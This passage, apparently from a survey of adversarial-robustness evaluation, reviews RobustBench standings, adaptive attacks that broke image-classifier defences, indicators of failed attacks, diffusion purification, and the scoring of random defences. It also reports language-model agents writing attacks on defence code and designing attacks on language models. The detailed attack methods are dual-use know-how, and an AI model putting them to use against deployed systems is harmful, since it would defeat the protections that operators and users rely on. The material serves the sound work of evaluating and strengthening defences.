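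Another column flags entries for which AutoAttack's result is potentially unreliable. The flag is based on a warning that the software gives when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than a further 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks. Croce and colleagues introduced it because of Xiao's network, where using 30 random restarts of Square Attack instead of one cut accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%. When they wrote, this was the only flagged entry.

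A marked defence has not necessarily failed. Square Attack was the strongest attack on most of the MNIST networks from 2020, including that of Mądry and colleagues, so they would probably be marked too.

### The standings

In late 2020, the leaderboard site, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, listed 65.87% as the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The README that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues publish with the *RobustBench* software gives later standings. In the copy of 22 May 2026, these are the first five of 76 models:

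| Rank | Network | Year | No attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WideResNet-94-16 | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2 | WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse | 2024 | 93.60% | 73.10% |
| 3 | WideResNet-82-8 | 2024 | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| 4 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The two numbers in a WideResNet's name are its depth in layers and its width as a multiple of a basic network's. The newest entries date from 2024, and the list includes only downloadable models, so it may lack some newer or unpublished ones. An ordinarily trained network ranks last, with 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% under attack. For ℓ2 perturbations of size up to 0.5, the leader has a robust accuracy of 84.97%, compared with 80.53% for the leader in late 2020.

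On ImageNet, the record robust accuracy at 4/255 was 59.56% in June 2024. The MeanSparse paper then claimed 59.64%. The README's example command for ImageNet uses 5,000 test images, in which case the difference would be four images.

A high rank applies only to the norm and budget tested. Croce and colleagues show this with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images altered with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% of them correctly, while three adversarially trained networks classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Averaged over all types of corruption, though, adversarial training helps.

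### What raised the scores

Croce and colleagues observed that the best entries were all still variants of adversarial training with PGD. Most of the gains since then have come from training larger networks on more images. The leaderboard contains pairs of networks that differ mainly in one respect, and comparing them gives a rough idea of how much each change helps. These networks come from Gowal and colleagues (2020 and 2021), Wang and colleagues (2023) and Peng and colleagues (2023).

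| Change | Networks compared | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training images | WideResNet-70-16 by Gowal (2020), without and with them | 57.14% → 65.87% |
| Better image generator | WideResNet-28-10 by Gowal (2021) and by Wang | 63.38% → 67.31% |
| Larger network | WideResNet-28-10 and 70-16, both by Wang | 67.31% → 70.69% |
| Modified architecture | WideResNet-70-16 by Wang and RaWideResNet-70-16 by Peng | 70.69% → 71.07% |

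CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers now add millions of synthetic ones made by diffusion models, networks that turn random noise into pictures. The second row lists the better generator as the only source of the gain, though other training details may have contributed.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured these effects systematically. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images. The images came from seven generator settings of different quality. They measured quality by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images that would be 0 for a perfect generator. To the results they fitted the formula

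L = A/Nᵃ + B·(1 + FID)ᵘ/Dᵇ + E·(1 + FID)ᵛ

where L is the test loss, which combines clean and attacked images, N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The other letters are constants. (The formula is rearranged here but equivalent to theirs.) The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the dataset grows. The third does not depend on either, so it sets a limit that only better images can lower. With perfect images, it would still be 0.48.

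The fit also predicted the losses of networks trained on two sets of images that were not used in making it. Bartoldson and colleagues used the fit to work out how to divide a given amount of computation between network size and data. The two should grow at nearly the same rate. With ten times the computation, the best network is about three times as large and is trained on a little over three times as many images.

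By this standard, the record holder at the time, Wang's WideResNet-70-16, was too large for the number of images it had seen. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of training computation to train a network less than a third of its size on more images. Their network reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for Wang's, and is third in the standings. Their WideResNet-94-16, trained with more computation, reached 73.71% and is first.

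The same formula predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic images and unlimited computation. Getting there would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors of 2024. The leading network took a little over 10²¹ operations, so the forecast extrapolates across nine orders of magnitude. It also assumes WideResNets and one training method. A better method could change both the limit and the computation needed to reach it.

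### People at ε = 8/255

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that the limit near 90% came partly from the test, because some attacked images might no longer match their labels. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, before or after the attack. Three members of the research team classified the attacked versions of these images and then the originals, and rated their confidence each time. GPT-4, a language model that can read images, also classified the attacked versions.

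If people classified all the remaining 7,371 images correctly, the average human accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%, and GPT-4's would be 85.31%. The researchers counted an image as valid if two of the four participants recognised it, or if one did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, about 7% of the test set, were invalid. For 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. Others showed no clear object.

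Without the invalid images, the leading network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, still about 17 points below the estimate for people, which rises to 96.46%.

The study gives good reason to doubt the benchmark users' assumption that a perturbation of 8/255 always preserves the true class, but its numbers are rough. All three participants belonged to the team that had predicted the limit. Their accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals, which implies that they also misread more than a tenth of the originals, so perhaps a third of their errors were unrelated to the attack. No one checked what was assumed about the other 7,371 images.

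Which images become invalid also depends on the network being attacked. Attacks on robust networks tend to change what people see in an image, whereas attacks on ordinary networks usually leave it recognisable. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing invalid images from the benchmark, but a list of invalid images made with one network may not suit another.

### The MeanSparse scores

The second entry in the standings is less convincing than its rank suggests. MeanSparse is a step that designers insert into a finished network without retraining it. Wherever an internal value lies close to its average, MeanSparse replaces it with that average, so that small variations do not pass through. Its designers claimed that this raised the robust accuracy of existing record holders under AutoAttack. The leaderboard's figures don't support the claim:

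| Original network | Its robust accuracy | Claimed with MeanSparse | Listed with MeanSparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |

Both listed figures are two to three points below the claims, and below the accuracy of the original networks. The README's table does not explain the difference, but it ranks models by best known accuracy, so somebody probably found a stronger attack. This is plausible because MeanSparse replaces some values with a constant, which has a derivative of zero, and this hides part of the gradient from Auto-PGD and FAB. The network can still pass RobustBench's first condition, because the gradient as a whole is not zero.

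The improvement that MeanSparse's designers reported no longer holds. This doesn't show that MeanSparse makes a network less robust, because the stronger attack, if there was one, may not have been tried on the original networks.

### Tuning a defence to the test

Everybody who submits a model to RobustBench knows which attacks it will face. Designers can run AutoAttack on many versions of a network and submit the one with the highest score. Even if they don't intend to cheat, that score may be partly due to weaknesses in AutoAttack's four attacks.

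Croce and colleagues anticipated the objection. They call for outside evaluations with adaptive attacks, particularly where the leaderboard marks a result as unreliable, and in the README they describe these attacks as complementary to AutoAttack. They also promise to replace AutoAttack if another standard attack proves consistently stronger with a similar amount of computation.

This reply depends on people being willing to attack other groups' models. Croce and colleagues themselves criticise an earlier site, RobustML, for relying entirely on outside evaluations, because it received too few. Their own leaderboard includes AutoAttack's result for every model, but that result remains the best known accuracy for any model that nobody examines further. Designers of later defences may then treat an inflated score as the record to beat.

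There is little sign that tuning has inflated the scores of ordinary adversarially trained networks much. In late 2020, RobustBench listed five such networks whose designers had also used another attack, and their accuracy under it was only 0.01 to 0.06 percentage points lower than under AutoAttack. But that attack also relied on gradients, so it might miss the same perturbations as AutoAttack. The risk of inflated scores is greater for networks with an unusual component. The overestimate was 11 points for Xiao's activation function and two to three points for MeanSparse, both much larger than the 0.38-point gap between fourth and fifth place on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard.

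## Defences that need an attack written for them

AutoAttack has overestimated the robustness of some networks with unusual components, so a defence that uses such components may need an adaptive attack. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one designed after the defence is complete, using everything known about how the defence works. If the designers then change the defence, they need a new attack.

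Hardly any designers of defences ran adaptive attacks in 2017, but a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, twelve for images and one for speech recognition, and broke all of them with known techniques. Most of the designers had tried an adaptive attack, but often they had reused one that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

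### k-winners-take-all

Xiao's network, which had 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack, uses the k-winners-take-all activation function, which sets all but the k largest values in each layer to zero. Suppose a layer produces the values 2.01, 2.00 and 0.50, and k is 1. The output is (2.01, 0, 0). If a tiny change to the image raises the second value to 2.02, the output jumps to (0, 2.02, 0). Because of such jumps, the loss stays roughly constant over a very small range of images and then switches to a different level. The designers intended this, because a gradient valid only within such a small range is of little use to an attacker.

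In their original test, Xiao and colleagues ran gradient attacks for only 20 to 40 steps, without restarts. They also transferred adversarial examples from a separately trained copy of the network and called this the strongest black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues disagree, because two networks with the same architecture can differ greatly internally. Even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can't disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less. Xiao and colleagues didn't run any black-box attack that queried the defended network directly.

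The new attack estimates the slope of the loss over a much wider region. At each of 100 iterations, it evaluates the network at 20,000 random points around the current image, with a typical change per pixel of 8/255, which equals the whole budget. According to the paper's text, the attack compares loss values at separate points, but the printed formula averages gradients. Comparing values works even if the loss is shaped like a staircase, with zero gradient on every flat step, because two points several steps apart show which way the loss rises.

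This attack reduced the accuracy of an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 from the claimed 13.1% to 0%, and of an adversarially trained one from 50.0% to 0.16%. The activation function had therefore made adversarial training almost useless, probably because it had disabled the attack used in training.

AutoAttack's 18.50% is for a different network, with a published accuracy of 52.4%, so the gap between 18.50% and 0.16% does not exactly measure the difference between the attacks. But AutoAttack's figure was certainly too high, as extra runs of Square Attack had shown. The attack by Tramèr and colleagues also evaluates the network far more often, at two million points per image, roughly 200 times the number of queries AutoAttack uses.

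### A detector that adds noise

Roth and colleagues (2019) proposed detecting adversarial examples by adding random noise to the image and measuring how the logits change. Their detector compares the predicted class's lead over each other class with and without noise, and rejects the image if noise reduces any of these leads by more than a set threshold. They reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks on a CIFAR-10 network at 8/255.

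These invented numbers show why it catches the usual attacks:

| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Found by PGD | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| Found by the Carlini–Wagner attack | 0.1 | −6 | 6.1 |

PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, which gives the wrong class an abnormally large lead. The Carlini–Wagner attack stops just past the decision boundary, where noise easily changes the label back. With a threshold of 3, the detector would reject both adversarial images and accept the clean one.

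Roth and colleagues tried an adaptive attack that combined PGD with averaging over the noise (EOT). The averaging makes the wrong label more stable under noise, but PGD still gives that label a large lead without noise, so the drop in the lead when noise is added remains suspicious.

An attack that gets past the detector has to produce an image whose logits look like those of a clean image. Tramèr and colleagues picked a clean image xₜ from another class and used PGD to minimise

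‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖₂²

where z stands for the full list of logits. The attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the results. A more elaborate version of the detector, with ten sources of noise, caught 10%. When the attack also averaged this new objective over the noise, the detector caught none, although it still rejected some clean images by mistake.

The same attack might fail if the detector protected an adversarially trained classifier, because it is hard to make such a classifier's logits match those of a different image. Tramèr and colleagues leave that combination as an open problem.

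### An ensemble tested with too few steps

Pang and colleagues (2019) trained several networks together and averaged their probabilities. Their training loss encourages the networks to assign different probabilities to the incorrect classes, which should make a perturbation that fools one network less likely to fool the others. This design does not obstruct gradients.

Some of the published results were odd, however. At a budget of 0.02, the ensemble appeared more robust than a leading adversarially trained network (30.4% against 27.8%). PGD was also less effective from a random start than from the original image. The designers had used ten steps of size ε/10, which add up to ε. A pixel that starts at its original value therefore reaches the edge of its range only if every step moves it in the same direction. From a random start, it may not be able to reach the far edge at all.

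Tramèr and colleagues improved the attack one change at a time, at a budget of 0.01. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it:

| Change | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original test | 48.4% |
| Step size tripled | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Repeats of that attack | 0% |

A different attack, by Brendel and colleagues (2019), starts from a badly distorted image that the network already misclassifies and follows the decision boundary back towards the original.

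Other defences among the thirteen failed because their designers had tested them with unsuitable attacks. Verma and Swami (2019) combined networks through a chain of exponentials and logarithms that made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing the unnecessary operations and using the Carlini–Wagner logit difference as the loss reduced accuracy from 57% to under 20%. Repeated attacks targeting each wrong class then reduced it to below 5%. Mixup inference blends the image with other images and averages the logits. It had seemed to raise robust accuracy from 42.5% to about 57%, but its designers' attack had averaged several finished adversarial examples. When Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in every gradient step, accuracy fell to 43.9%.

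"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" concluded that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences it tested and that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. The second conclusion is too strong for at least some of the thirteen. Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size, later reduced the accuracy of Pang's ensemble to zero without being modified for that defence. AutoAttack did the same to the 2020 defence by Pang and colleagues that uses a different training loss. The noise detector is harder to attack automatically, because the standard attacks have no term for avoiding rejection.

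### Six indicators of a failed attack

Many of these mistakes leave traces while the attack runs. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, developed six automatic checks and paired each with a remedy:

| Indicator | What sets it off | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Replace the faulty component on the backward pass (BPDA) |
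| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by 10% or more on average at 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 | Average over random draws or nearby points (EOT) |
| Silent success | The last image of the attack is not adversarial, but an earlier one was | Return the best image found |
| Incomplete optimisation | At least 1% of the total improvement in the loss came in the last ten steps | Use more steps or a larger step size |
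| Transfer failure | The image fools the simplified model used by the attack, but not the real defence | Include every part of the defence in the attack |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation | Change the loss |

A tester first runs the two gradient checks on a few images and fixes any problem before attacking the whole set. The next three checks come after the attack. If they find nothing and the attack still fails, the tester tries an unconstrained attack on a small sample.

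Silent success is a widespread programming error in which an attack returns its last image even if an earlier one fooled the network. Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD code of the four most popular Python libraries for adversarial attacks. AutoAttack has a related problem, because it returns the original image when it fails. Somebody who wants to transfer its results to another model therefore loses the perturbations that nearly worked.

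They tried the checks on seven defences, with 100 images each. The table shows robust accuracy for five of them, under the original attack, two versions of Auto-PGD and the repaired attack:

| Defence | Original | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
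| Deep neural rejection (a detector) | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (one of its detectors) | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |

Auto-PGD cannot attack JPEG compression directly, so the figures in that row come from examples transferred from the undefended network. The DLR loss did poorly on deep neural rejection because that detector gives unfamiliar images nearly equal scores for all classes, which makes the denominator of the loss almost zero.

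Two indicators stayed active on k-winners-take-all after the repairs, which suggested that a stronger attack was possible. Tramèr and colleagues' results on other networks with the same activation function support this.

The experiment is a favourable test of the indicators, because Pintor and colleagues chose defences that others had already broken and knew which repairs worked. Two networks whose tests were sound triggered none of the indicators. On six other networks, most of them from RobustBench, the unconstrained attack failed on between two and ten of the ten images tried. Pintor and colleagues call all six evaluations unreliable. That is probably too strong for ordinary adversarially trained networks, whose measured accuracy barely changed when their designers added other attacks. If an attack fails at unlimited distance, its search is flawed, but the failure does not show how many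 adversarial examples the search misses at 8/255. As with the earlier warning signs, an evaluation can be unsound even if it triggers none of the indicators.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

In 2024 Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere". It stacks several copies of the image at different resolutions, adds noise and other random changes, and feeds them to one network. Small linear classifiers read class scores from several of the network's layers. A rule called CrossMax then combines these scores in three steps:

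1. In each layer, subtract the highest score from all the scores.
2. For each class, subtract its highest score across the layers.
3. For each class, return the third-highest score across the layers.

The rule keeps one layer from deciding the result. Suppose three layers give classes A and B the scores (5, 1), (4, 2) and (0, 9). An ordinary average favours B by 4 to 3. After the first step the scores are (0, −4), (0, −2) and (−9, 0), and the second step changes nothing. Because there are only three layers, this example uses the second-highest score for each class instead of the third. That score is 0 for A and −2 for B, so A wins.

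Fort and Lakshminarayanan claimed a robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. They also showed that steering a blank image towards "cat" with an attack produces cat-like features. Robust networks often behave this way, and the result suggested that gradient attacks were working properly.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that they were not. The attack from the original evaluation passed only 60% of the tests described earlier, which run an attack on a defence modified so that adversarial examples certainly exist. Plots of the loss also showed tall spikes, most of which disappeared when the researchers held the random changes constant.

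They then attacked networks trained with the published code, at a budget of 8/255. Each line below PGD adds to the attack in the line above it:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| CrossMax replaced by an average during the attack | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the random changes | 27.5% | 19.5% |
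| Different loss, more steps and more averaging | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result per image, with a modified Auto-PGD added | 10.9% | 13.6% |

After plain PGD, the largest single improvement to the attack on CIFAR-10 came from attacking a version of the network without CrossMax and transferring the resulting adversarial images to the full network. CrossMax selects one layer's score for each class, and the selection can change abruptly, whereas an average passes gradients back through all the layers.

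These figures come from 100 images and ten runs, with a standard deviation of about two points, so they are uncertain. The conclusion doesn't depend on the exact values, because even AutoAttack's figure for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues is about four times 10.9%. Zhang and colleagues could not test the larger networks behind the highest claims because the designers had not released them.

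The first version of this re-evaluation ran several attacks in sequence and mistakenly measured each perturbation from the previous attack's result instead of the original image, so the total perturbation could reach ten times the budget. Fort found the error. The corrected attack saves its images to disk, and a separate program checks them against the original images and the defence. Anyone who writes a new attack for one defence needs a check like this, since few other people will run that code.

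### Dummy classes and the wrong definition of success

A defence can also make AutoAttack's results unreliable by changing what the network's outputs mean. DUCAT, by Yanyun Wang and colleagues (2024), doubles the number of classes. On CIFAR-10, each of the ten real classes gets a dummy partner, and the network is trained to assign clean images to the real class and adversarial examples to its dummy. If the network outputs "dummy cat", the defence reports "cat".

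AutoAttack tries to make any other logit larger than that of the true class. Take a picture of a cat whose logits during an attack are 2 for "cat", 5 for "dummy cat" and 1 for the strongest other class. By the usual criterion the attack has succeeded, because 2 − 5 is negative, but the defence still reports the correct label. The attack really succeeds only if

max(z_y, z_y+K) − (largest logit among all the other classes) < 0

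where y is the true class and y + K its dummy. In the example the left side is 5 − 1 = 4, so the attack has failed.

If a tester counted the dummy class as a wrong answer, the defence would look weaker than it is. But scoring the final label makes the defence look stronger than it is, because the attack stops at or keeps producing images in the dummy class, which count as correctly classified, and misses perturbations that would lead to another real class.

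The attack of Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, lowers both logits together. It maximises

L = α · CE(z/s, y) + (1 − α) · CE(z/s, y + K)

with α = 1 / (1 + exp(−c · (z_y − z_y+K)))

Here CE is the cross-entropy loss, and s, the gap between the two largest logits, removes the effect of their scale. The weight α shifts the attack towards whichever of the two classes has the larger logit. With c = 2, close to the best value in one experiment, the example gives α ≈ 0.002, so the attack focuses almost entirely on "dummy cat". When the two logits are equal, α is 0.5. A very large c makes the attack switch abruptly between the two classes, which worked less well.

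Yu and colleagues tested networks that combined DUCAT with different forms of adversarial training. These are the robust accuracies at 8/255:

| Network | No attack | AutoAttack | DAWA, 100 steps | DAWA, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, CIFAR-10 | 88.81% | 58.61% | 32.01% | 29.52% |
| MART training, CIFAR-10 | 80.65% | 50.18% | 40.65% | 39.83% |
| Consistency training, CIFAR-10 | 89.51% | 57.18% | 34.04% | 31.32% |
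| PGD training, CIFAR-100 | 70.71% | 25.20% | 16.56% | 10.55% |

A figure caption in the same paper gives slightly different numbers for the first network, 56.80% under AutoAttack and 26.42% under the long version of DAWA, but the drop is still about 30 points. The new results suggest that DUCAT gives up much of the robustness of ordinary adversarial training for higher clean accuracy, though it had earlier seemed to improve both.

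Part of the drop may come from using the right criterion. A tester could merge each class with its dummy by taking the larger of the two logits and run AutoAttack on the ten merged scores. Yu and colleagues argue that attacking the combined output is not enough, but their results don't separate the effect of the new loss from that of the corrected criterion.

### Searching for an attack automatically

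Experts often build adaptive attacks from the same components. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) introduces Adaptive AutoAttack, a program that searches for a good combination of them. It can choose among eight attacks, their settings, and many losses, including the logit matching that broke the noise detector. It can also simplify the network for the attack by removing a layer or replacing a layer's gradient with that of a simpler function.

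The program first chooses how to simplify the network. It tries the possible simplifications with Auto-PGD as a fixed attack and keeps the one that produces the most adversarial examples on the real defence. It then builds a sequence of attacks. For each position in the sequence, it tries many candidates on a small set of images, keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images and repeats. It then removes the images on which the chosen attack succeeds, so the next attack has to succeed on different ones.

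Against ten of the 24 defences, the program found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and against the other 14 its results were similar or slightly better. It therefore automates a good part of what Tramèr and colleagues had done by hand. But many of its components come from existing attacks, and Yao and colleagues say that it cannot invent truly new ones. It can remove a layer only if the layer's input and output have the same size, which would rule out removing CrossMax, which turns several rows of scores into one. Its search also has no rule for working out that two outputs stand for the same class.

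### Language models as attackers

A language model can read a defence's code and write an attack for it, so it is not limited to a fixed list of components. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in *AutoAdvExBench*. They narrowed more than 600,000 research papers down to 211 that proposed a suitable defence with public code, and got the code of 46 to run, which gave 51 implementations. They added 24 defences from a self-study course, whose creators had rewritten them to be easy to analyse.

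The attacker receives the code and 1,000 images and must return perturbed images within the usual ℓ∞ budget. An attack succeeds if it cuts accuracy to less than half the clean accuracy. A perfect score is unlikely under this criterion because some defences work. The network of Mądry and colleagues, for example, keeps just over half its clean accuracy under AutoAttack.

General-purpose coding agents, which are language models that can run programs and correct their own work, broke none of the 51 research defences. Carlini and colleagues then built an agent that worked through four tasks in order. With Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on research code, it completed them for the following numbers of defences:

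| Task | Completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image and return its scores | 31 |
| Make the defence differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a successful one-step attack | 13 |
| Carry out a successful iterated attack | 11 |

The models failed at the first task on twenty defences, before robustness could be tested. Old software was a particular problem, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a programming library. When gradients existed but pointed in useless directions, the model never found the right correction.

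The course defences were much easier than the research defences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an earlier model, broke 18 of the 24 course defences but only six or nine of the 51 research defences (the paper gives both numbers). Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 13 of the 24. Giving the model a published attack on the same defence did not help much, so it had trouble both carrying out known attacks and inventing new ones.

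These scores are from early 2025, and coding agents have improved greatly since then, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models could do. In *Claudini* (2026), more recent agents designed algorithms for attacking language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, although the results were significantly worse when the agents had no access to the earlier methods' code.

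## Diffusion purification and the evaluation of randomised defences

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, which clean images with a generative model before classification, did badly in the 2018 tests. Researchers later tried the idea again with diffusion models, which produce much more realistic images. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced DiffPure and claimed a robust accuracy of about 71% on CIFAR-10, more than the best adversarially trained networks of the time. Later tests measured less than 50%, and less than 20% under the strictest scoring rule. The scoring rule affects the result because DiffPure can give the same image a different label each time it runs.

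### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing it a little at a time. DiffPure starts partway through this process. It adds a moderate amount of noise to the input, uses the diffusion model to remove it, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. Neither network needs adversarial training.

The noisy image is

x(t) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · n

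where n is Gaussian noise with a variance of 1 in each pixel value, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the time t goes from 0 to 1. For ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, DiffPure stops at t = 0.1. With the usual noise schedule, α is then about 0.90 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. Diffusion models usually put pixel values on a scale from −1 to 1, where a budget of 8/255 allows a change of 0.063. The noise in each pixel is therefore about five times as large as the largest permitted perturbation.

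Nie and colleagues expected noise of this size to mask the perturbation but leave the object recognisable. They proved that the distributions of clean and adversarial images become more alike as noise is added. But the theorem gives no measure of how alike they are at t = 0.1, and a perturbation can survive noise that is typically larger than it in each pixel. If all 3,072 values change by 0.063, the perturbation has an ℓ2 length of about 3.5. The noise is spread over all directions, so its component along the perturbation is typically only 0.32, about a tenth of the perturbation's length.

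Diffusion purification must add enough noise to disrupt the adversarial perturbation without erasing the object in the image. The diffusion time t sets the amount of noise. In the DiffPure experiments, accuracy on clean images fell steadily as t increased, while robust accuracy first rose and then fell.

The main test used AutoAttack on 512 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, with gradients averaged over 20 random draws. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 70.64% with a WideResNet-28-10 classifier and 71.29% with a WideResNet-70-16, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 in the comparison. DiffPure also seemed to work for several norms at once. With a ResNet-50, it kept 70.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks and 70.9% under ℓ2 attacks of size 1, whereas a network adversarially trained for ℓ∞ kept 49.0% and 19.2%.

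### Gradients through a hundred steps

On CIFAR-10, DiffPure removes the noise in 100 small steps, running the diffusion network once per step. Ordinary backpropagation keeps the internal values of every step in memory. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) could fit at most 20 steps on a 40 GB graphics card. They also estimated that one experiment with 30 network evaluations, 200 attack iterations and 20 random draws takes almost ten days on one card.

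BPDA with the identity function avoids the problem, but DiffPure kept 81.45% accuracy against it, far more than against attacks with better gradients. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that diffusion purifiers noticeably change even clean images, so the identity approximates them poorly. The identity works better for JPEG compression and simple blurring, which change the input less.

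Nie and colleagues computed gradients with the adjoint method, whose memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps. It describes the removal of noise with a differential equation, then solves a second equation in the opposite direction to reconstruct the intermediate images and compute the gradient. The gradient would be exact with infinitely small steps, but real steps introduce errors. Suppose one step turns x into x − 0.1x². Starting from x = 1, the step gives 0.9, and the true derivative is 1 − 0.2 · 1 = 0.8. The adjoint method has only the end point, so it computes 1 − 0.2 · 0.9 = 0.82. Such errors can build up over 100 steps.

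Lee and Kim compared adjoint and exact gradients on a deterministic version of DiffPure with ten steps, few enough for ordinary backpropagation. Its robust accuracy was 70.47% against attacks using adjoint gradients and 35.96% against attacks using exact ones.

For the full version, they attacked a surrogate process that removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. They backpropagated through the surrogate and tested the resulting images on the real defence. The surrogate's exact gradient only approximates the defence's, and a coarse surrogate makes the defence look stronger. DiffPure had 46.84% accuracy with 20 surrogate steps, 50.12% with 10 and 62.93% with 4.

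Checkpointing can give the exact gradient through all 100 steps. The program saves the image after each step but discards the network's internal values. During the backward pass, it recomputes these values one step at a time, which takes more computation but far less memory. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) bases its attacks on this method.

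The recomputed steps have to match the original ones. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) describe several ways earlier code could fail. Rounding can shift the times at which the diffusion network runs, and the program may draw new noise instead of reusing the old. Some purifiers also compare the image with the original input during purification, and earlier code ignored this path from input to output.

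### The first corrections

Lee and Kim attacked DiffPure with 200 iterations of PGD and 20 random draws per gradient, using the same budget and number of images as the original test. With the WideResNet-28-10, accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with the surrogate. The attack was otherwise the same, so the poor adjoint gradients account for the difference. With the WideResNet-70-16, accuracy was 51.13% with the surrogate. *ADBM* (2024) lowered this to 45.83% with a further adaptive attack.

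AutoAttack was weaker than PGD here, leaving the smaller classifier with 63.60% robust accuracy even with surrogate gradients. It ran for only 100 iterations, so the comparison isn't quite fair. It also counts a single successful run as a success, even if the result was due to chance, which may have made it less effective.

The accuracy of GDMP, a purifier that guides the cleaned image back towards the input, fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06%. Without the guidance it was 38.44%, so the guidance, which was meant to preserve the object, had mainly helped the attacker. Adding a diffusion purifier also lowered an adversarially trained network's accuracy under PGD from 69.03% to 58.24%. Nie and colleagues had reported that this combination improved robustness, but their test used adjoint gradients.

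### Four ways to score a random classifier

All these figures come from defences whose output is random, and better gradients don't settle how to score them. Suppose each run of a defence misclassifies an adversarial image with probability 0.2, independently of the other runs. An attacker who can submit the image ten times succeeds at least once with probability

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

The table gives the expected score under four rules for the image and for a second image that fails 60% of the time. A tie in the vote counts as correct.

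| Scoring rule | Image that fails 20% of runs | Image that fails 60% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| One random run | 80% | 40% |
| Average of ten runs | 80% | 40% |
| Worst of ten runs | 10.7% | 0.01% |
| Majority vote of ten runs | 99.4% | 36.7% |

Averaging over several runs gives the same expected accuracy as a single run, with less random variation. But an average accuracy of 80% over a test set could mean that every image is misclassified a fifth of the time, or that a fifth of the images are always misclassified and the rest never are. With ten tries per image, an attacker would succeed on about 89% of the images in the first case and 20% in the second.

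The right rule depends on how people use the classifier. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argues for scoring a defence by the worst of several runs when an attacker needs only one success and can easily retry, as with a login system. The result must include the number of tries, because an attacker who can keep trying will eventually beat any classifier that sometimes fails. Scoring by the worst run also counts mistakes the classifier makes without an attack. In the paper's tests, DiffPure's accuracy on clean images was 90.98% on average but 76.56% when all ten runs had to be correct.

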